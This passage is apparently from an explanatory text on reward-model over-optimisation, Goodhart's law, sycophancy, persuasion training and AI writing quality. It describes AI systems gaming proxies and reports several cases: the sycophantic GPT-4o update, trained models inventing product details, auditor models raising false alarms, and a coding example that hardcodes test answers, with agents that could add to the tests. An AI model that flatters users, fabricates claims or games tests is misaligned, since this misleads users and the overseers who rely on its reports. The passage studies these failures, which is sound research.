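| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
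| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Here, picking the best of 16 answers achieves 90% of the possible gain. Beyond 147 answers, extra choice makes the result worse.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, rather than deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The RL formula can't be right for very small changes, since its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

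RL needs a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Larger proxies had a smaller b and a higher peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

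The popular KL penalty didn't improve the true score at any given divergence, and its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

The averages conceal individual results, such as the answers chosen for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n at 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With n at 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With n at 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model is itself only a reward model, and most people would probably disagree with that ranking. The experiment therefore measures the gap between two reward models and leaves out any gap between what raters approve of and what is actually good.

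### Why the true score falls

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, and Gao and colleagues use these four categories to interpret the curve.

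*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are usually not the best players. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, then:

expected lead in quality = lead in proxy score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

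If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality only 1 point above average. Expected quality still rises with the score, so noise of this kind can't explain why the true score falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers outside the range where the proxy was accurate. If the longer answer was better in every comparison the reward model learned from, the model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where extra length helps. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

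Length can also mislead through *causal* Goodhart. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the formulas might not hold for stronger ones.

The size of the proxy's errors also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that very heavy optimisation may be useless or even harmful, depending on how common extreme errors are. If huge errors are rare but not extremely rare, the proxy has probably badly overrated the answers with the highest scores.

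Optimising an inaccurate proxy doesn't always make the true score rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy can overrate every answer by the same amount and do no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. It also cites theoretical work from 2025 in which the true score can improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

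### Proxies that cannot be gamed

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when raising a proxy reward can never lower the true reward. It defines a proxy as *hackable* if the proxy and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns 1 proxy point and cleaning the other two rooms earns none, although the owner would value the second plan twice as highly. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, a plan that scores higher on the proxy is never worse for the owner. Such a plan leads by at least one room, and counting the kitchen can reduce that lead by at most one.

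That guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose one plan is to clean the attic 60% of the time and do nothing else. It scores 0.6 on average by both the proxy and the owner's standard. Another plan is to clean the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen every time. It averages 0.5 by the proxy but 1.5 by the owner's standard, so the worse plan now scores higher by the proxy.

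Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If every random policy is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't remove the problem. A language model that samples its words is a random policy, so almost any reward model with errors is hackable in principle.

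For a finite list of policies, however, such as the robot's eight fixed cleaning plans, a useful unhackable proxy exists under a mild condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition in a correction to the original theorem. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The condition is that these points do not all lie on one straight line.

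These theorems describe what could happen, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. Their definition also counts reversals that would never occur in training. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, but no robot will discover that policy while learning to wash dishes.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical standard, which counts optimisation as reward hacking only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. Best-of-60,000 in the table above does not meet this standard, because its score of 0.66 is above the starting score of zero. With those constants, the score would fall below zero only after about 24 million answers.

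### Later tests of the curve

Some newer methods train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the RL formula fits their results well when GPT-4 is the judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. The pattern can appear before training has gone through the comparison data once.

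The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In one medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a science experiment, the true score fell 22 percentage points from its peak.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points after RL against a proxy reward. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four earlier mistakes. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a limit on divergence would have had to be extremely tight to prevent the damage.

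The 2022 experiments left it unclear how much extra rating data helps. Aouad and colleagues derive an upper limit on the improvement:

largest gain = σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread in quality between answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. If p is 0.01, the second limit is 2.6 nats with 600 comparisons and 8.7 nats with 300,000. Divergence beyond the limit brings no further benefit. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 84%.

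To test this, they trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a model, this time a 70-billion-parameter reward model, in place of human judges. The best achievable true score rose almost exactly in line with the square root of ln M. For the smallest reward model, ln M without the square root fitted nearly as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than that for this precise formula.

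### Sycophancy

Even a reward model that predicted raters perfectly would pass on their biases. The best-studied bias is towards *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering users when honesty or good advice would require something else. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an analysis of existing human ratings in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views.

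A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose half of a policy's answers agree with the user, and agreement adds 0.2 to an answer's score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gives an agreeing answer a 55% chance of being preferred, which is barely noticeable in a single comparison. Training raises the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 55% with a penalty strength of c = 1, and to 69% with c = 0.25. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how the bias passes from comparisons to the reward model and then to the policy. It proposes a change to training that prevents agreement from increasing and otherwise keeps the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce.

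Ratings are not the only cause of sycophancy. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and that models trained without reinforcement learning did so about as often as those trained with it. People often agree with each other in writing, so a good text predictor would sometimes agree too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at successive stages of training. It tests whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, repeats the user's opinions, or is too protective of the user's self-image.

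*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?", with no new information, reversed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks. This suggests that the models weren't steering reliably towards the truth. They may have been steering towards the user's approval, or they may just have had a habit of giving way when challenged. To tell these apart, a researcher could have the user mention that they lose respect for anyone who backs down without a reason. A model that steers towards approval should then keep its answer.

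Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models on personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions were deceptive or illegal. According to the technology news site The Decoder, people affirmed the actions 39% of the time, and the models' rates were between 38 and 55 percentage points higher. The 49% therefore seems to be in percentage points, which would mean the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did.

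In experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. Yet in an earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated sycophantic AI as higher in quality and more trustworthy. Asking raters to judge "quality" instead of "which do you like" might therefore not remove the bias toward sycophancy.

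### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become extremely sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter account, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It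 also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations.

Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. To see how this could happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The change in weights is enough to make training favour the flattering reply, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

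OpenAI's tests before release didn't reveal the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks didn't include a test for it. The company decided to release the model because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

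The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because, like the training, it measured users' approval. If users reward flattery in training, other users will probably reward it in a test. The company therefore selected for approval twice, first when training the model and again when deciding to release it.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

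OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even if A/B tests looked good, and that it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to let some users try new versions early, to emphasise long-term satisfaction more when using feedback, and to offer a choice of personalities.

This is good evidence that user approval can lead a developer away from what the developer itself considers quality. It is weaker evidence about which change was responsible, because OpenAI wrote only that each "may have played a part" and added that in some cases the model's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse.

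### Training for sales, votes and engagement

Companies may also want to train models on what customers buy or what voters support. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social-media posts about real news stories. El and Zou prompted them to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, who read two versions of each message and chose one.

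In the simpler training method, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the versions that most of the audience had chosen. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, in percentage points above 50%.

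| Task | Model | Gain | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

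Some of the falsehoods were small but commercially useful. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, the reported death toll of "at least 78" became 80. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements.

El and Zou's results are more mixed than the consistent trade-off they describe between success and honesty. Llama's posts became more engaging and less false. The abstract pairs a 4.9-point gain in votes, which came from Llama, with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, which came from Qwen. Qwen gained only 2.4 points in that run. When they described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average.

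The sales results for Qwen also raise doubts about whether the audience's choices caused the rise in misrepresentation. Training with the simpler method barely increased Qwen's sales, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches, or from roughly 9 to 15 in 1,024. Fine-tuning a model on its own pitches may increase misrepresentation regardless of which pitches the audience prefers. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the increase comes from the audience's choices.

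The gains in persuasion carried over to people. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2% of the time. But real customers can return a product that doesn't match its description, while the simulated ones judged only the pitch. El and Zou acknowledge that people who can check facts might penalise fabrication and so reduce the problem.

### What ratings get right

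Ratings still provide some information about quality. Raters notice when an answer is off-topic, incoherent or rude, and OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In 2022 the company reported that raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That preference could reflect a shared taste for pleasing answers, but InstructGPT models also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

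The over-optimisation curve supports the same conclusion because it rises at first. A developer who stops near the peak gets a better model than one who never uses ratings. Finding the peak requires a measure other than the proxy, such as fresh judgements from people who didn't supply the training data.

Developers can also move the peak by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing the same total distance, d, into k equal rounds:

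true score = d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round peaks at a true score of 1.36, while four rounds covering the same total distance would reach 3.24. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and it must fail if the rounds become too short. New comparisons can correct a reward model that overrates apologies, because raters will soon tire of reading apologies. They are much less likely to correct one that overrates flattery, since the raters overrate it too.

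## Essays, stories and reports, where only a judge's opinion is available

An astronomer could point out the mistake in the false essay about the seasons. But plenty of AI prose is accurate and still tiresome to read, and no program can check for that. A developer who wants a model to write well has to rely on people's opinions, or on another model that predicts them.

### What copy-editors object to

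People often call bad AI writing "slop". In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define the term. They sorted the experts' answers into a list of faults, which they refined after five professional copy-editors tried it.

| Group | Fault | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Density | Too little content for the number of words |
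| Usefulness | Relevance | Material that doesn't serve the task |
| Accuracy | Factuality | False or invented claims |
| Accuracy | Bias | Slanted wording, or no point of view where the text needs one |
| Style | Structure | Repetition and stock sentence patterns |
| Style | Coherence | Badly organised sentences or paragraphs |
| Style | Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language |

Three of the copy-editors then marked faults in news articles and in short answers to search queries. They largely agreed on where the faults were. In the articles, between 64% and 80% of the passages one copy-editor marked overlapped with passages another had marked. But they hardly agreed on whether a whole text was slop. They gave that label to an average of 36% of the articles, and two people applying it at random at that rate would agree 54% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement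 beyond chance (0 is none and 1 is perfect), was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of copy-editors.

Texts with more marked passages were more likely to be labelled slop, so the overall verdicts weren't arbitrary. Irrelevance, thin content and poor tone predicted the label best. But the copy-editors agreed much less about relevance and tone than about factual errors, so two of the three best predictors are hard to score consistently.

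Shaib and colleagues also gave the copy-editors' guide to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini. These models called between 3% and 8% of the texts slop, and their agreement with the copy-editors was no better than chance. This alone is weak evidence against the models, because the copy-editors didn't agree with each other either. The models failed more clearly at finding the faulty passages. The copy-editors had highlighted well under a fifth of the text that GPT-5 highlighted.

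### Faults that reward models favour

Training can encourage some of these faults. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of AI prose: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to contain more of it while changing as little else as possible. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, for example, "healthy blood pressure" became "hemodynamic homeostasis". They then compared the choices of four reward models and three chat models with the majority choice of three people.

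The models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The models chose the list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases. Flattery caused most trouble when chat models acted as judges. They chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time.

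All four reward models had learned from the same collection of human preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that collection, when only one of the two answers contained a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. This bias is about as slight as the one towards agreement in the sycophancy example, and RL can amplify it in the same way.

In the original comparisons, jargon may often have come with real expertise. The rewritten answers had the jargon without the expertise, and people generally didn't prefer them. This looks like the causal form of Goodhart's law, as with padding and length. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer always lost, which modestly reduced the models' disagreement with people, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

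### Familiar phrasing and the loss of variety

Another common complaint is that AI stories and jokes resemble each other. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this partly to *typicality bias*, a tendency of raters to prefer text that seems familiar. They model a rater's score as:

score = true quality + α × ln(starting probability) + noise

The starting probability is the base model's probability for the answer, and it serves as a measure of how typical the text is. If α is above zero, raters give extra credit for typical text.

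The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The more predictable answer in a pair tended to get a higher mark for helpfulness, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model was used to measure predictability. This is good evidence that raters favour typical text. It is less certain that they favour it because it is typical, since a clearly written answer may be both easier to predict and more helpful than an equally correct but muddled one.

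The effect on training follows from the formula for RL with a KL penalty of strength c. Putting the biased score into it gives:

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/c) × e^(true quality ÷ c)

Suppose a base model can produce eight equally good jokes about coffee. It produces one of them 30% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If α is 0.5 and c is 0.25, the exponent is 3, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by three. The most common joke's share rises to 79%, although it is still no better than the others. If c is 0.1, the exponent is 6 and the share is 99%. A rater who sees one joke at a time can't tell that thousands of other people have been given the same one, so ratings of single answers can't penalise the repetition.

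Models keep some of their variety after training. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking a model for five jokes, for example, with their probabilities. On a scale where 0% means identical outputs, this raised average variety from 30.0% to 62.5% for jokes, from 22.2% to 34.7% for stories and from 11.4% to 21.9% for poems. Human raters also saw more variety. For jokes, though, asking for five without probabilities raised the score to 58.8%, so the probabilities contributed little.

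Preference for the familiar doesn't explain every repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some model families lose most of their variety in supervised fine-tuning and others in preference training. Some models are more varied than the text they should match.

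Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, object that variety among bad outputs is worth little. They asked Llama models at different stages of training to write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. They counted only programs that ran without errors and returned something, and treated programs that gave the same outputs as the same. Preference-tuned models had more duplicates among their working programs, but they wrote so many more working programs that they still produced more distinct ones. For example, if a base model wrote 8 working programs that all did different things, and a tuned model wrote 28 that did 14 different things, the tuned model would repeat itself more but still offer a wider choice.

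They found a similar advantage for stories, where the evidence is weaker. GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity on scales from 0 to 1, and each pair of stories scored:

quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

Two base-model stories with a quality of 0.3 each and a similarity of 0.2 would score 0.07. Two tuned stories with a quality of 0.8 each and a similarity of 0.6 would score 0.26, even though they are more alike. The result therefore depends heavily on how the judge rates quality, and an AI judge may give higher ratings to the style that preference training produces. Without the adjustment for quality, the tuned models' stories were less varied than the base models'.

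### A reward built from experts' edits

If ordinary ratings favour jargon and familiar phrasing, a developer could train on the judgement of professional writers instead. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that expert writers had edited, typically making about eight changes to each. Every paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing, and the models were trained to predict these scores and to pick the edited version.

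They tested their reward models on 4,729 pairs of texts for which people had chosen the better one. The best model agreed with those choices 74% of the time. A leading general-purpose reward model agreed 60.5% of the time, despite scoring 93% on a standard test of reward models. OpenAI's o3 scored 64% and GPT-4o only 41%, which is worse than guessing. In one set of pairs, each with a human text and an AI text, GPT-4o agreed with the experts just 7.5% of the time because it nearly always chose the AI text.

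Part of the new reward model's success may come from recognising AI prose, since an AI detector that does not assess quality scored 65% on the same test. The reward model did no better than chance on pairs judged by members of the public. Those judgements are noisy, but the result suggests that the model learned the standards of professional writers and that these differ from the public's.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to improve 100 drafts by GPT-4o and Llama. Other models, fine-tuned on the experts' edits, produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Nine professional writers ranked three versions without being told how they were made. The first drafts had an average rank of 2.26, randomly chosen revisions 2.09, and the reward model's choices 1.58. Most of the improvement came from choosing among the revisions. Choosing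 the best of 20 is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 2 nats, so the experiment doesn't show whether the writers would still agree with the reward model after heavy training against it.

### Blind comparisons with trained writers

The most direct test of quality is to compare AI and human writing side by side. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) gave people and models the same task of writing an excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of a given award-winning author, with detailed instructions on content. The human writers had trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the usual route for creative writers in the United States. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now well out of date.

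Twenty-eight MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt without labels, and chose the better one for style and for overall quality. In a second round, the AI excerpts came from versions of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on one author's complete works.

The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one. With only two options, each of these odds is the inverse of the other. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt, then:

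odds ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. The table shows all the results converted in this way.

| Readers | AI version | Style: odds ratio | Style: AI chosen | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Prompted | 0.16 | 29% | 0.13 | 27% |
| General | Prompted | 1.06 | 51% | 1.82 | 57% |
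| MFA-trained | Fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General | Fine-tuned | 16.65 | 80% | 5.42 | 70% |

General readers already preferred the prompted AI excerpts for quality, while MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human ones. Training a model on general readers' choices would do little to remove the style that MFA-trained readers dislike. Those choices would also be a noisy reward, because general readers barely agreed with one another about quality, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 for MFA-trained readers.

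After fine-tuning, both groups favoured the model's excerpts. The model was trained to imitate books and received no score for quality, so the standard of quality came from the choice of text, as in pretraining. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés accounted for part of the link between how detectable an excerpt was and how much MFA-trained readers disliked it, but only before fine-tuning.

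With a little more training, the same network can therefore write better prose than a chat model usually does. However, the comparison covers only short pieces, and the human writers were also working in someone else's style, so it doesn't test much of what writing a good novel requires.

### Revising an essay for an AI judge

A model's output can drift towards a judge's tastes even when the model's parameters don't change. This happened in an experiment described in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), which used 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. One copy of GPT-3.5 scored an essay and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. The researchers repeated this five times, then had people with a background in the humanities score every version by the same rubric.

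The AI judge's scores rose and then levelled off at a high mark, but the human scores improved much less and fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The human scores for depth, detail and style soon stalled or fell.

Using an AI judge was not enough to cause the gap between AI and human scores. A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was also not statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the history. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model with the same history misinterpret the rubric in the same way. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and human scores for its essays were still rising at the end.

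The revisions that professional writers preferred in 2025 were scored by a reward model trained on experts' edits. It scored each revision separately, without any exchange between it and the writing model. Revising for an automatic judge can therefore improve prose if the judge's standard comes from outside the writing model.

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the two copies together raised the judge's score, but the writing copy may not have been pursuing a higher score. It also received advice, and a model that only follows advice would have written much the same essays.

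### Auditors that raised false alarms

A report of an investigation can be partly checked if someone knows what there was to find. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor, a model that questions another model to uncover unwanted behaviour. They planted hidden behaviours in the system prompts of the models it questioned.

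The first attempts gave each investigation its own score. One version used ordinary models as targets and rewarded concerning findings, while another used targets with a planted behaviour and gave a yes-or-no reward. Both went wrong because the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or describe conclusions they hadn't established, and some pressed their targets to confess.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This comparison was harder to exploit. A dramatic report can impress a judge who sees only that report, but a judge who also sees a second report on the same target can more easily notice that the evidence is thin.

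Comparison alone didn't keep false alarms low. If every target in training has a planted behaviour, an auditor can always report a problem without being wrong, much as the CoinRun agent could always run right. The best version therefore spent half its training on targets with no planted behaviour. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also learned to run controlled experiments, varying the scenario and noting how the target responded, instead of pressing the target to confess.

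### Judging research proposals

No one can set a correct answer in advance to the question of which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict experienced researchers' choices between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them.

At first the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about which techniques would work, and others came from misreading a proposal. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five left 92, on which the estimated human accuracy was 77%.

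The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, narrowly above chance on a test of this size. Almost all the others were within the range that guessing could produce. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

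The test leaves out the many pairs on which researchers disagreed, so it measures models only where human judgement is unusually consistent. *IdeaTaste* (2026) used a broader standard. It had language-model agents read a field's literature up to 2025 and write proposals, then compared these with the papers the field published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of matching the researchers' choices. They were better at finding the directions researchers went on to pursue than at turning these into concrete approaches. A proposal could score badly even if it was better than anything the field published.

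### Whether the model or the judge is at fault

AI prose could be poor because the model doesn't optimise for quality at all, or because it optimises accurately for a poor judge's tastes. The faults match what was rewarded, which supports the second explanation. Reward models favour jargon and vagueness, and auditors raised false alarms when alarming reports earned high scores. But this shows only what training selected for, not what the model itself optimises for.

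A model that wrote to please its reader should change its style when the reader changes. The excerpts in the style of famous authors nearly test this, because the prompts called for literary prose and gave examples of it. The models still produced clichés that MFA-trained readers disliked, which is better explained by a persistent habit than by accurately aiming to please those readers. Fine-tuning shows that the networks could learn to do better, although it may also have taught them things about each author that a prompt couldn't convey.

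A model that aimed at quality would still miss it if its judgement were poor. If GPT-4o were choosing between its own draft and a better human one, its preference for AI text would lead it to keep its own. The TASTE results suggest that newer models are similarly weak at judging research. Neither result shows what a model represents internally while it writes, since Leela's network could rate a position correctly and still play the wrong move.

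Models seem to lack good material as well as style, so some of the gap has nothing to do with aims or judges. When Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu scored various models' writing from 30-word prompts, the median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 out of 10, against 8.9 for award-winning authors. With much more detailed prompts, the newest models improved to about 7, while MFA students given the same details reached 8.6. The scores came from the researchers' own reward model, which had learned to mark AI prose down, so the exact differences are doubtful.

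A better test, like the one with the astronomer, would keep the task fixed and change only the reader. Researchers could tell the model that an editor at a literary magazine will read the story, or that an online volunteer will rate it, without describing what either likes. If both readers get the same story about Elias and the lighthouse, habit is a better explanation than an attempt to please them.

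## Coding agents scored by automatic tests

A computer can run a program and check whether the output is right, but it can't check whether a story is good. In RL from verifiable rewards, developers use such checks to train coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. The agent receives a task, such as fixing a bug, and submits its code. The reward is usually 1 if the code gives the expected output for every input in a test suite, and 0 otherwise.

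A reward based on automatic tests is a closer proxy for quality than a rating, because a confident tone can't turn a failed test into a pass. But a test suite covers only a few of the possible inputs, and it usually doesn't measure whether another programmer could understand the code.

### Three programs with the same score

Suppose the task is to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. A leap year must be divisible by 4, and if it is divisible by 100, it must also be divisible by 400. The tests cover 2023, 2024, 2026 and 2028. The table compares three programs over the 400 years from 2001 to 2400.

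| Program | Tests passed | Years right |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the full rule | 4 of 4 | 400 |
| Checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 | 4 of 4 | 397 |
| Returns the expected answer for the four test years and fails on all others | 4 of 4 | 4 |

Each program earns a reward of 1. If a model writes all three for the same task, none scores above the average, so the update doesn't favour the correct one. The second program makes an ordinary mistake about 2100, 2200 and 2300. The third is *specification gaming*, often called reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend.

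A test for 2100 would expose the second program, but an agent that can read the tests could add 2100 to its list. Developers can keep some tests hidden to prevent this. If they pick ten hidden years at random, the list will almost certainly fail, but the second program has only a 7% chance of failing. Hidden tests are therefore much better at exposing crude cheating than small errors.

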